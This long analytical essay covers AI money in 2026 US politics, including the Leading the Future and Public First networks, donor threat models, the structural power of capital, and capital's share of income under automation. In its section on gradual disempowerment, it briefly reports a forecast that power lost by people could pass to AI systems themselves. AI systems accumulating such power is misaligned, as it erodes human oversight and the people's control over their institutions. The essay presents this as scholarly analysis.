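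Even a united business community can lose when an issue draws wide public attention. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) gives examples including Swiss referendums on immigration and executive pay. But Swiss business associations defeated a proposed inheritance tax after they described it as a threat to small family firms and the press took up the argument. Mark Smith's *American Business and Political Power* finds that American business loses legislative battles when the public is against it. The issues that unite companies, such as tax rates and air pollution, also get the most media attention.

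This contradicts Thomas Ferguson's principle that parties don't compete on anything that threatens all major investors. Ferguson would expect both parties to stay silent about taxes on AI wealth, while Smith would expect a public argument that the owners could lose. Smith's evidence is limited, however, because it comes from legislative battles, which begin only after someone has made a proposal. The same limit applies to *When and why does business lose*, a study of European Union policy. It finds that business often loses once the European Commission has proposed a law, but can still defend itself if the proposal causes little controversy.

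AI is somewhere in between. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, which Rogelberg reported in June 2026, it ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen faster than any other. In an NBC News poll that March, 57% of voters thought its risks outweighed its benefits, but people can dislike AI without basing their vote on it. Public attention also depends on the policy option. Data centres already attract a lot of attention in some places, and a tax on capital probably would too, but reporting rules are likely to keep attracting little.

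### Threats that cost nothing

Chamon and Kaplan propose an answer to Tullock's puzzle that doesn't assume money has little influence. An interest group can reward a candidate for supporting its policy, but it can also threaten to fund her opponent if she refuses. If the threat works, the group keeps its money, and the campaign accounts contain no record of its influence.

In their example, a group gives $2,000 to the stronger candidate and threatens to give her opponent $10,000 if she won't cooperate. Refusing would cost her the $2,000 and hand the opponent $10,000, so the group gets as much support from her as $12,000 would buy without the threat. The weaker candidate receives no money but faces the same threat. If he refuses, his rival gets $10,000 instead of $2,000, so the group gets $8,000 worth of support from him.

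The model's most striking result is that, in a close race, a group can narrow voters' choices without spending anything. A candidate adopts the group's unpopular policy as long as doing so loses her no more votes than she would lose if the group gave her opponent as much as it could. Her opponent makes the same calculation, so both adopt the policy and the group pays neither of them. Voters who dislike the policy then have nobody to vote for.

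Chamon and Kaplan applied this idea to the sugar industry in 1998. Eleven of its PACs had at least $10,000 each in reserve, so together they could threaten every House winner with giving $110,000 to an opponent. Across 435 seats, those threats add up to about $48 million, or 40 times what the industry's PACs actually gave in House races. But the PACs had only about $800,000 in reserve in total, enough to carry out about seven of the threats, so the strategy works only if few legislators defy it at once. A billionaire with a super PAC could carry out many more threats.

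The evidence that groups behave this way is suggestive at best. PACs that gave to both parties rarely gave to both candidates in the same race, as the model predicts, but a group that only wanted access to the likely winner would also give to just one candidate. Tobacco PACs cut the Democrats' share of their contributions from 49% in 1990 to 21% in 1998, after Democrats had supported laws and lawsuits against the industry. Chamon and Kaplan admit that explicit threats are hard to document.

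If advertising moves almost no votes in a general election, *T* is close to zero and a candidate has little reason to give way to a threat of spending. She has more to fear in a primary, where Kalla and Broockman note that interest groups may find it easier to threaten politicians. Chamon and Kaplan's model leaves out primaries, although they say that groups often punish legislators in them. Candidates may also give way because they overestimate what the money can do. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that AI super PACs spend partly to send "a signal to other politicians".

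Munger's objection to Ferguson also applies to the deterrence argument, which can fit any level of spending by treating small sums as successful threats and large sums as direct influence. But if candidates who faced a credible threat dropped their proposals more often than similar candidates who faced none, low spending would no longer be evidence of low influence.

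## The view that rival AI fortunes keep choices open

The pluralist answer to the worry about AI money is that rich people disagree about policy, so when one of them opposes an option, another may sponsor it. A threat to fund a candidate's opponent is much weaker if someone else has promised to defend the candidate.

Suppose a super PAC threatens to spend $10 million against any candidate who supports licensing AI companies, and a rival group promises $6 million to defend such candidates. If money works equally well on both sides, a candidate who supports licensing is only $4 million worse off. If the rival group promises the full $10 million, she loses nothing. The rival group's money protects her equally whether it comes from a donor who fears a catastrophe or a company that wants licensing because it would burden a competitor.

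But the rival donor will protect only positions it can accept. If the same candidate proposes a tax on AI fortunes, which both donors dislike, the second donor may withdraw its $6 million and leave her facing the first donor's full threat. Two opposed donors can therefore keep licensing open as a policy choice while making the tax riskier to propose, so it matters a great deal what America's AI donors disagree about.

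### Leading the Future and Public First

The larger of the two main networks, Leading the Future, began in August 2025. Fortune (2025) described it as a $100 million venture backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. It has a lead super PAC and two affiliates, one that supports Democrats and one that supports Republicans. It says it will "oppose policies that stifle innovation" or that help China overtake the United States in AI, and will also oppose politicians who support such policies.

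The network's leaders want one national set of rules. Josh Vlasto, who helps run it, told CNBC that it does not oppose state laws in principle and that it supports the weaker version of New York's RAISE Act that became law. But Common Dreams reported that its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has opposed state rules and urged Congress to adopt a White House framework that would override them.

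Two former members of Congress, the Republican Chris Stewart and the Democrat Brad Carson, founded Public First Action in November 2025, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC*. It is a nonprofit that works with three super PACs: one for Democrats, one for Republicans and one for both. Stewart and Carson presented the super PACs as an answer to people trying to "buy their way out of sensible AI regulation", as quoted in Built In's *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

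When Anthropic (2026) announced its first donation to the group, it listed four shared priorities: transparency from the companies that build the most powerful models, a strong federal framework, export controls on AI chips, and rules aimed at AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks. The group opposes preemption "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards".

The "pro-AI" and "pro-safety" networks agree on more than their labels suggest. Both say they want federal rules and protection for children online. Carson told CNBC that preempting state laws would be natural if Washington produced a comprehensive law. The networks disagree mainly about how much a federal law must contain before it replaces state laws, which gives voters a real but fairly narrow choice.

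Each side also has money at stake. Leading the Future's main donors invest in AI companies or help run them, and lighter rules could raise the value of their holdings. Critics cited in Citation Needed's *Public First* suspect that Anthropic promotes policies that would help its business. Anthropic replies that good regulation means more scrutiny of companies like itself, and that transparency rules should spare smaller developers. Leading the Future says its framework would create jobs and protect users. Molly White, the independent researcher behind Citation Needed, says in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026) that the fight "really mirrors the corporate competition between OpenAI and Anthropic". The pluralist can accept all this, because rivals with commercial motives still disagree about policy.

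### What companies gave and what people gave

Most of the election money with a known source came from individuals, although news reports often describe the contest as OpenAI against Anthropic. By the end of March 2026, Leading the Future's main super PAC had raised $75.5 million, according to the federal filings collected in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026). Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $12.5 million each. These four people gave more than 99% of the total. The only company among the top donors was Perplexity, which makes an AI search engine and gave $100,000.

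Leading the Future announces larger totals than this. In April it said that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*. Some of the difference may be money that its affiliates raised, but pledges can also go unpaid. The network had said that the Brockmans would give a second $25 million early in 2026. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reports that the money never came, and that Brockman told OpenAI's staff in June that he had no plans to give more. Ten days earlier, OpenAI had said that no outside political group represented its views.

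Anthropic donated $20 million of its own money to Public First Action in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Anthropic says the group cannot use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office.

For two months almost nobody outside knew about this restriction. Transformer revealed it in April in *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*, after asking Anthropic whether the gift complied with the ban on political contributions by government contractors. Until then, several large news organisations had assumed the $20 million would pay for campaign advertising. Transformer thought the mistake probably helped Public First, because politicians who believed Anthropic would back them could support stronger rules with less fear of losing an election. If so, the protection worked like the threats in Chamon and Kaplan's model,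 in which candidates respond to money that nobody has spent, although here nobody was allowed to spend the money on them.

The restriction still leaves some room for political influence. Public First Action ran advertisements that praised Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey congressman, and asked people to phone and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". Because such an advertisement doesn't tell anyone how to vote, it may not count as political activity under tax law. Anthropic's gift could also pay for education that other donors would have funded, freeing their money for campaigns.

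Anthropic's executives and staff gave separately. Citation Needed lists $3,154,900 for Public First's super PACs under the company's name, but the money came from six people who work there. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million and another employee gave $999,900. Staff at Google and OpenAI gave too, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). Anthropic also has a conventional PAC, funded by voluntary gifts of up to $5,000 a year from each employee, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026).

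Public First's election money is harder to trace than Leading the Future's. Its Democratic super PAC had raised $20.7 million by the end of September. According to Transformer's figures, about $15.4 million of that (74%) came from Public First Action, which doesn't disclose its donors. Transformer's opinion piece *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* criticised this arrangement. Build American AI doesn't have to name its donors either, but Leading the Future's central super PAC names nearly all of its donors.

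The pluralist case depends on how many independent fortunes there are. Public First Action said in June that it had raised more than $80 million (Axios, *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million*, 2026). This is good evidence that AI wealth is politically divided if the money came from many unconnected people. But if most of it came from people whose wealth is in Anthropic shares, those donors may behave much like a single patron. The public filings aren't enough to determine which is true.

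### What wealthy Americans wanted

Pollsters rarely reach the very rich, because there are few of them and they guard their privacy. In the best-known attempt, published in 2013, the political scientists Benjamin Page, Larry Bartels and Jason Seawright surveyed roughly 100 rich people in the Chicago area. The respondents' median wealth was $7.5 million, according to Kamarck and Muchnick, and the mean was about $14 million, according to Demos' *Democracy and the Policy Preferences of Wealthy Americans*.

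The rich respondents were more conservative than the general public on taxes, economic regulation and especially social welfare. Wade, a sociologist who summarised the results, reports that 17% of the rich thought the government should redistribute wealth to reduce inequality, compared with 53% of the public. The richest, with at least $40 million each, seemed even further from public opinion. Two-thirds of the respondents had given money to politics, an average of $4,633, according to The Society Pages.

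If today's AI donors think as these people did, they could argue fiercely about preemption and still agree that nobody should tax their fortunes. But it is far from certain that they do. Page and Bartels (2013), in *The 1% aren't like the rest of us*, call the work a pilot study that needs repeating nationally. The sample came only from the Chicago area, whose rich in the early 2010s were not AI investors. A person with $7.5 million is also much closer in wealth to an ordinary professional than to someone who can give $25 million to a super PAC.

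Technology founders may differ politically from other rich Americans. David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders in 2017 and compared their views with those of other groups, including campaign donors. Their paper, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019), reports that the founders were liberal on redistribution, social issues and globalisation but conservative on regulation, a combination few other rich Americans shared. The researchers think this pattern partly reflects the founders' underlying values, not just their financial interests.

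This is encouraging for the pluralist because it suggests that a new fortune's effect on politics depends on the industry it comes from. If wealth in a country moved from oil or finance to technology, redistribution might gain rich supporters, but stricter regulation would face more opponents.

The AI donors of 2026 don't fit that prediction very well. They are spending heavily on both sides of the argument about regulation, and neither network lists redistribution among its aims. One reason may be that the founders' survey measured opinions, and someone can support higher taxes in a survey without ever spending money to promote them. The disputes over regulation have also changed. In 2017 the technology industry's disputes were more often about matters such as gig work, whereas many of Public First's donors work at companies whose own products they consider dangerous. The survey is now nine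 years old, older than every AI company in this section except OpenAI, and many founders may have changed their minds.

### What voters wanted in 2026

Most Americans want more regulation of AI. When Anthropic announced its February gift, it cited a poll in which 69% said the government was "not doing enough to regulate the use of AI". Content Engine's *Pro-Innovation, Pro-Family Organization Launches To Fight for AI Safeguards*, a press release for a new advocacy group, cited another poll in which likely voters preferred safeguards on AI companies to no restrictions by 81% to 10%.

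The same poll described two imaginary candidates. One supported AI innovation but wanted safeguards, especially for children, while the other said that the United States could not restrict AI because China would get ahead. Voters chose the first by 77% to 13%. The choice was easy because the first candidate offered both innovation and protection, and few real candidates would describe their position as the second one did. The poll's sponsor also wanted to show that safeguards are popular.

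These polls also provide little evidence of which network voters agree with. Leading the Future and Public First both claim to support safeguards, so a voter in the 81% could be happy with either. Pollsters would have to ask about particular laws and mention their drawbacks to find out which policy choices voters are missing.

Data centres are the clearest case because the question is about something specific and visible. The Gallup poll that found 70% of Americans against building them nearby is good evidence of opposition, though a person can object to a local project without wanting a statewide moratorium.

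AI may also have become more important to voters during the year. In the Blue Rose Research survey reported in June, it ranked 29th of 39 issues. *The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the main groups in AI politics, reports that 56% of voters in NBC's November exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results aren't directly comparable, because the first survey ranked AI against other issues, while voters in an exit poll can call any number of issues important. The exit poll question also covered data centres, so some voters may have been thinking of their electricity bills.

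### Money from outside the AI fortunes

A policy option that no AI investor likes could still attract other funders, and several have appeared. The Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC launched in June 2026, has the clearest aims of these. Constantin (2026), in *Guardrails Alliance*, describes it as a $5 million effort by technology workers and unions. Gage names the American Federation of Teachers, the American Association of University Professors and employees of AI companies among its backers. The group wants strong safety rules and workers' rights, and it campaigns against candidates of either party whom Leading the Future supports.

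Guardrails Alliance is small. It had nearly $400,000 in the bank at midyear, and *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that it would spend $1.2 million in its first general-election campaign. That is less than 1% of what Leading the Future says it has raised.

Its influence may not depend only on its budget, however. Some OpenAI employees said in July that they would pool more than $200,000 for the group, which would help oppose a network that Brockman, their company's president, had helped fund. The Guardrails Alliance claims that pressure from inside and outside OpenAI made Brockman withdraw his second gift. His message to staff gives this some support, because it says he felt "terrible" that the super PAC had become such a distraction for them. If the claim is right, complaints from skilled workers helped keep $25 million from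 the other side before the employees had announced any donations, though workers can put that kind of pressure on a donor only while the donor still needs them.

A conservative coalition that includes the Heritage Foundation and the Institute for Family Studies planned to spend at least $10 million in 2026 on lobbying and advertising for tougher AI rules, according to Axios' *New conservative group launches push for tougher AI rules* (2026). Its members focus mostly on families and children. The pluralist can count the coalition as a separate patron only if its money comes from people without large AI investments.

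More than 90 labour, consumer and civil-society groups have jointly proposed the People's AI Action Plan, which the AI Now Institute announced as an alternative to the White House's plan. The plan helps keep choices open mainly while policy is being drafted.

Some billionaires also pay for causes that don't increase their own wealth. Kamarck and Muchnick mention Tom Steyer, a former investor who spent his own money running for president because he was concerned about climate change. Chris Larsen, whose fortune comes from cryptocurrency, started a super PAC that supported a New York candidate who favoured stricter AI rules. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute tokens then worth hundreds of millions of dollars, and two years later the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most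 powerful AI systems. One unusual donor can keep an idea alive for years, although paying for research and open letters is different from protecting a candidate in a primary.

### Which options have a wealthy patron

The table compares the main policy options with the positions of the large AI donors. It uses what the networks and companies have said in public, which may differ from what they tell politicians in private. A dash means none of the polls above has a figure for that option.

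| Policy option | Public support | Large AI donors in favour | Large AI donors against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federal preemption | — | Leading the Future | Public First, unless the federal law is stronger |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | 69% want more regulation in general | Public First and Anthropic; Leading the Future accepts New York's final law | Leading the Future opposed a stricter version |
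| Audits or licensing | — | Anthropic, for independent evaluation of the most capable models | Leading the Future, if it thinks the rules "stifle innovation" |
| Liability | — | Not a stated priority of either network | None has made it a stated priority |
| Limits on capability, or a pause | — | Anthropic, for a government power to block dangerous releases; neither network for a general pause | Leading the Future, probably |
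| Data-centre moratoria | 70% oppose a data centre in their area | None | Leading the Future |
| Taxes on capital or wealth | 53% favoured redistributing wealth, in research published in 2013 | None | Not a stated priority of either network |
| Public ownership | — | None | Not a stated priority of either network |

In February Anthropic emphasised transparency. By July it thought transparency alone was insufficient, and wanted governments to verify companies' safety claims, impose civil penalties and have a way to "slow or block" the release of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe. This is close to licensing. So the pluralist case works quite well in the upper half of the table, where a rich company supports a strict option and candidates who adopt it can hope for help.

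The large AI donors offer voters much less in the lower half of the table. Neither network lists liability, a general pause, taxes on wealth or public ownership among its aims. For taxes and public ownership, this fits Thomas Ferguson's principle about interests that all major investors share. The empty cells do not prove that donors removed these options, since a network that exists to influence AI rules may leave taxes to other groups. The lack of declared opponents is also hard to interpret, because there may be no proposal to oppose.

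Unions are the most likely funders of campaigns for wealth taxes, and a health-care workers' union proposed a tax on billionaires in California. But unions have many other things to spend money on, and Ferguson puts organised labour's share of spending in 2016 at 7%, which suggests that unions could not replace the AI donors nationwide.

Data-centre moratoria are the best evidence against the idea that an option needs a rich sponsor. Yildirim (2026) reports in *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* that Leading the Future campaigns against candidates who support moratoria. No large AI donor funds the other side, yet Gage counts 41 local measures on data centres that went before voters in ten states in November 2026. Residents could see the problem, and organising a vote in one town or county costs far less than a state initiative or a race for Congress.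 No town can set up a licensing system for AI models or take a public share in OpenAI, so supporters of those options have no comparably cheap way to reach voters.

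## The view that lost bargaining power matters more than donations

The arguments so far have been about money that people spend on politics, but owners also influence governments because governments depend on their investment and taxes. Political scientists call this the structural power of capital. For example, a town that gets a third of its taxes from one data centre has a reason not to offend the owner, even if the owner never donates to a politician.

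Ordinary people have a similar kind of bargaining power, because states need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If machines took over most of that work, people would lose this power while the machines' owners gained more of it. Elections could continue, but parties would have less reason to offer what most voters want. On this view, even a complete ban on political donations would not solve the problem.

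### When a reform costs jobs

The American political scientist Charles Lindblom once thought that whenever one interest group grew too strong, others would organise against it. He later rejected this idea, according to the organisation Social Science Works. Corporations had far more money, knowledge and connections than other groups, and governments had a special reason to listen to them, because high unemployment brings governments down. In 1977 Lindblom called this "the privileged position of business". *Politics is no Match for Business*, an essay on his work, applies the term to Elon Musk's dealings with the social democratic government of Brandenburg, the German state where Tesla built a factory.

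Companies can have this power without organising. If a reform lowers the profits they expect, each invests a little less for its own reasons. Jobs disappear, voters blame the government, and the next government is more careful. Lindblom thought of this as an automatic market punishment for reform. It may also help explain why American companies donate so little to campaigns, a puzzle Gordon Tullock raised.

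### A tax that leaves investment alone

Przeworski and Wallerstein (1988), in *Structural Dependence of the State on Capital*, tested the idea with a formal model and concluded that it is false for policies already in force. With the right taxes and transfers, private investment can continue under almost any division of consumption between workers and owners. A tax on uninvested profits can make this possible, because companies deduct whatever they invest.

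Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a project that will bring in $110 million a year later. If the tax rate is 20%, deducting the cost saves the company $20 million in tax, so the project costs it $80 million. The next year it pays 20% of the $110 million and keeps $88 million, a return of 10%. At a tax rate of 30%, the project costs $70 million and brings in $77 million, which is also a return of 10%. The government collects more, but investing is just as attractive, provided the company has enough other profits to deduct the cost from.

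If the rate is 20% this year and owners expect it to be 30% next year, the project costs them $80 million and brings in $77 million, so they would lose money and would probably wait. If the rate is *t*₁ now and *t*₂ when the project pays off, each dollar the project costs them returns 1.1 × (1 − *t*₂)/(1 − *t*₁). An expected increase lowers this return, even though a high rate that stays constant does not. Przeworski and Wallerstein likewise found in their model that policies that would not reduce investment once in force do reduce it while investors are waiting for them.

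In a democracy, that wait usually includes an election campaign. A candidate who promises the tax may cause investment to fall while voters are still deciding, before she can show them that it would recover. She could promise to let companies deduct this year's investment at next year's rate, which would restore the 10% return in the example. But investors would have to believe her, and believe that the rate wouldn't rise again.

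The historical effect seems real but modest. Swank (1992), in *Politics and the Structural Dependence of the State in Democratic Capitalist Nations*, studied 16 rich democracies from 1965 to 1984. Low business investment was associated with corporate tax cuts, especially during economic crises, but the cuts were fairly small and governments still had choices. The data cover tax changes that governments made, so they can't show how often parties left a tax increase out of their platforms.

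### Why elites gave others the vote

People without property have had their own ways to put pressure on governments. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that nineteenth-century elites extended the vote to prevent revolution, even though the new voters would use it to redistribute wealth. A ruler could calm a crowd with money, but the crowd had no guarantee that the payments would continue after it went home. Letting poorer people vote made the promise of redistribution more credible because it gave them power over later decisions.

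Some of the history fits this view. Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands all introduced democratic reforms after the revolutions of 1848 in France and parts of Germany, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*. But Democratic Audit also notes that many large demonstrations produced no obvious reform.

This theory gives some comfort to people who worry about AI. If the vote was valuable because people would keep it after the threat of revolution had passed, they might also keep it after the state stopped needing workers. But the vote would be worth much less if no party offered the policies people wanted.

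### When the state no longer needs workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions need people to function. A state that needs skilled workers and willing soldiers has a reason to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs people to staff the police. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may matter more than elections but is easy to overlook, because no society has been without it.

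"Gradual Disempowerment" describes a slow loss of human influence as AI replaces people in the economy, culture and government, without a sudden seizure of power by machines. Taxes on AI profits could replace taxes on wages. Automated surveillance and weapons would leave fewer police officers and soldiers who could refuse an order. People might still vote, while politicians relied on AI systems to determine which laws to pass. Some of the lost power could go to the AI systems themselves rather than to their owners.

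Redistribution might not restore people's influence. Kulveit and colleagues point out that if most people lived on payments from the state, they would depend on the state more than it depended on them.

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about incentives. They think states and companies care about people because people bring in taxes and profits and can threaten those in power by voting or revolting. The "intelligence curse" is the loss of the incentive to invest in people once AI does their work. Parents might still want human teachers, for example, but the state would no longer have an economic reason to pay for schools. A state that taxed AI companies to fund a basic income for everyone might also fall behind states that didn't.

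In *AI's Real Dangers for Democracy*, Jackson and Woolley (2025) write that AI may concentrate wealth and power while "preserving only the façade of democracy". They argue that rich owners tolerate demands for redistribution because they value an educated workforce, and ask what happens when owners believe that AI can replace those workers. Owners could come to believe this before AI can actually do the work. Jackson and Woolley also suggest that technology billionaires may want to keep some features of democracy, because a powerful autocrat would threaten their independence.

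*AI's economic peril to democracy* (Bell and Korinek, 2024) warns that inequality weakens democracy, and that a weakened democracy is then less able to reduce inequality. If this is right, voters may find it easier to get taxes on AI wealth offered as a policy choice now than after the wealth has accumulated.

This is still mostly a forecast. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers' share of American national income has stayed at around 60% for more than a century. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI while people lose power. But people who are losing their jobs still have votes and some bargaining power, and might use them to interrupt that progress. Kulveit and colleagues expect this to be difficult, because companies would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and governments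 would fear falling behind other countries.

### How an option disappears without a donor

In a hypothetical country, three AI companies each supply 10% of the government's revenue. One of the two main parties wants its platform to include a higher tax on capital.

The party asks economists how much the tax would raise. They estimate that it would add 2% to the government's revenue if all three companies stayed, but that each company has a 5% chance of leaving the country. The expected loss from departures is 1.5% of revenue, so on average the government would still gain. But there is a 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, chance that at least one company leaves, and each departure would cost the government a tenth of its revenue. If that happened, the government would have to cut pensions or schools, and would probably lose the next election.

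The party drops the tax. The other party sees the same estimate and never proposes the tax. Voters then choose between two platforms that leave it out, although no company has made a donation or a threat.

If thirty companies each supplied 1% of revenue, the expected loss would still be 1.5%. But the chance of losing a tenth of the budget would fall to about one in a million if the companies decided independently. A cautious party might then keep the tax in its platform. Dependence on a few companies can therefore reduce voters' options even when the expected loss from a policy stays the same.

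Dropping the tax might be good judgement, since voters who saw the estimate might reject the tax too. Przeworski and Wallerstein's result supports the stronger complaint that, if the damage to investment is mostly temporary, parties may be withholding a policy that voters would welcome once it was in force.

### What can leave and what can't

In the example, the government's bargaining power depends on whether the companies can leave. The owner of a finished data centre can't take the building or its power connection abroad, so a government has more bargaining power after construction than before. This advantage may not last, because the chips need replacing every few years and the owner can install the next ones somewhere else. AI models and patents are also much easier to move than buildings.

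Large companies can cross borders easily, while the agencies that enforce the law are often small, short of money and confined to their own territory. *Algorithmic A-Legality* (Veitch, 2025) quotes Paul Nemitz, an adviser to the European Commission, who calls this a "power asymmetry".

But mobility doesn't make taxing capital impossible. Wallerstein and Przeworski (1995), in *Capital Taxation with Open Borders*, found that mobility adds to the constraints on governments only when investors expect taxes to rise. With stable rates, a government can collect substantial taxes on uninvested profits whether or not capital can move. They concluded that mobility did not convincingly explain the fall in tax rates over the previous fifteen years.

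Governments can also tax companies according to where they do business. American states already divide a company's profits by its share of sales, employment and capital in each state, a method called formulary apportionment. *The Starving State* (Stiglitz, Tucker and Zucman, 2020) describes Stiglitz's unsuccessful campaign in the 1990s to have countries adopt it. A highly automated company would have few employees to count, but it could not move its customers, so it could avoid a tax based on sales only if it stopped selling to them.

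Voters would also keep their legal power to tax. If wages shrank as a share of national income, as some economists forecast, only owners of capital would have much left to tax. Drago and Laine expect governments to depend heavily on taxes from AI companies. Parties would therefore probably still offer some tax on capital, but they might stop offering a higher rate or promising to spend the money on people whose work was no longer needed.

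### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine base their argument on "rentier states", which get most of their income from a natural resource rather than from taxing their citizens' work. Such states often neglect their people, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money. In 2022, corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average member country of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Oil supplies about 30% of government revenue in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and mining supplies about a third in the Democratic Republic of Congo.

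These figures also show the weakness of the measure. Norway and Congo depend on resources to a similar degree, yet almost three-quarters of Congolese people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, while Norway's public oil fund is worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Norway was already a stable democracy with a capable civil service when it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research that is encouraging for established democracies. Masi and Ricciuti found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

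But Norway is only a partial test. Most of its public revenue still comes from outside the oil industry, and its economy still needs Norwegian workers. Oil fields also can't move abroad. Norway's success also involved a form of public ownership, and voters could choose that option for AI only if some party offered it.

A comparison of two dictatorships provides better evidence that bargaining power matters. Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per person, a little over $8,000 a year. Between 1971 and 2010, child mortality in Oman fell from 159 deaths per thousand births to 9, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, whom Drago and Laine quote, attribute generous welfare in oil-rich autocracies such as Oman largely to rulers' fear of revolt. Drago and Laine think AI surveillance and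 autonomous drones could remove that fear.

### Telling the two views apart

Either donors or structural power could keep a tax on AI wealth off the ballot, so researchers can't tell which was responsible from the tax's absence alone. They would have to look at when and where parties drop options.

| Evidence to look for | If donors are responsible | If lost bargaining power is responsible |
|---|---|---|
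| Effect of limiting donations or funding campaigns publicly | Missing options return | They stay missing |
| Places where parties drop options | Wherever donors can fund attacks, even without a local AI industry | Mostly where AI companies supply much of the revenue or employment |
| Timing | When a super PAC enters the race or a primary approaches | When companies are choosing where to build |
| Rules that owners dislike but that barely affect investment | Parties drop these too | Parties still offer them |
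| Change as automation spreads | Fewer options as donors' political spending grows | Fewer options as the state needs fewer workers, even if political spending stays the same |

In the United States the two explanations are hard to separate, because some of the people who fund AI super PACs also run or invest in the companies that decide where to build. Local government may offer a cleaner test. Researchers could follow counties before and after a data centre starts paying taxes, and compare them with similar counties without one. If local candidates stopped proposing higher taxes on data centres once the revenue arrived, and campaign spending hadn't changed, structural power would be the better explanation. The researchers would also need to survey residents, who might have come to like the revenue.

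## Would automation concentrate wealth, and would that enlarge political spending?

Donations and structural power both become bigger worries if automation makes a few owners much richer. For political spending to grow too, income has to move from workers to owners, ownership has to become more concentrated, and richer owners have to spend more on politics. None of these steps guarantees the next. For example, if a public fund owned most of a country's machines, nearly all of the country's income could go to capital without creating any major donors.

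### From wages to capital

Economists divide national income into wages, which go to labour, and profits, interest and rent, which go to capital. Capital's share in rich countries has historically been between 20% and 40%, according to *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. How that share changes as machines accumulate depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how readily firms switch between workers and capital when their relative prices change. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of machines, and firms respond by using 20% more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

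Each extra machine tends to earn less than the one before. Trammell and Patel give the example of a third hammer, which is of little use to someone with two hands. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is below one, the return on capital falls faster than the amount of capital grows, so owners' share of income shrinks. If it is above one, the return falls more slowly than capital grows, and their share rises. In the standard formula, the ratio of capital income to labour income is proportional to (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ), where K/L is capital per worker. The table starts from a capital share of 40% and holds technology fixed.

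| Capital per worker | Capital share if σ = 0.5 | Capital share if σ = 1 | Capital share if σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's level | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| 4 times as much | 14% | 40% | 57% |
| 100 times as much | under 1% | 40% | 87% |
| 10,000 times as much | under 0.1% | 40% | 99% |

Most past evidence supports the left side of the table. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily replace labour, at least in the United States. Digital capital may be different. Jerbashian (2026), in *On the elasticity of substitution between labor and ICT and IP capital*, finds that computers, software and intellectual property together substitute for labour, while traditional capital complements it. The elasticity of substitution between labour and all capital combined is still below one, but it has been rising.

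*AI-Augmented Capital-Skill Complementarity* (Luduvice and Pinheiro, 2026) estimates that the elasticity of substitution between AI and a combination of skilled workers and equipment is about 0.89. This suggests that AI has so far made skilled workers more useful. But the paper's data on AI hardware end in 2024, and it estimates AI's weight in production at only about 2.4%. Systems that can do a whole job unaided could have a very different effect.

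Labour can also lose income when the elasticity is low, because AI can take over tasks that people used to do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) models this with an elasticity of 0.5 between tasks. In its extreme scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, and the economy is 32% larger than it would be without AI. These figures imply that total wages would be about the same as without AI, while capital income would be roughly 80% higher. In the modest scenario, the economy is only 1.6% larger. The paper attaches no probabilities to the scenarios. It was published through the Anthropic Institute, which is part of a company with an interest in the subject.

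Trammell and Patel go much further, expecting machines eventually to do everything workers can, after which capital's share of income would approach 100%. Jones and Tonetti emphasise "weak links", tasks that only people can do, which would hold back output even after machines had taken over most other tasks. While such tasks remain, the people who do them can still earn a good deal.

In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, Albrecht (2026) accepts that capital's share of income would probably rise but doubts that it would reach 100%. Reaching 100% would require either that machines replace people perfectly in every task or that capital keep accumulating forever. Accumulation stops once new machines earn less than the return savers demand, which Albrecht puts at perhaps 3% to 5% a year after depreciation. AI equipment depreciates quickly because better equipment replaces it. Wossnig (2026), in *Simulating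 a Post-Automation Economy*, assumes a rate of 18% a year for AI computing. At that rate, a machine would have to earn 21% to 23% of its price each year to attract buyers.

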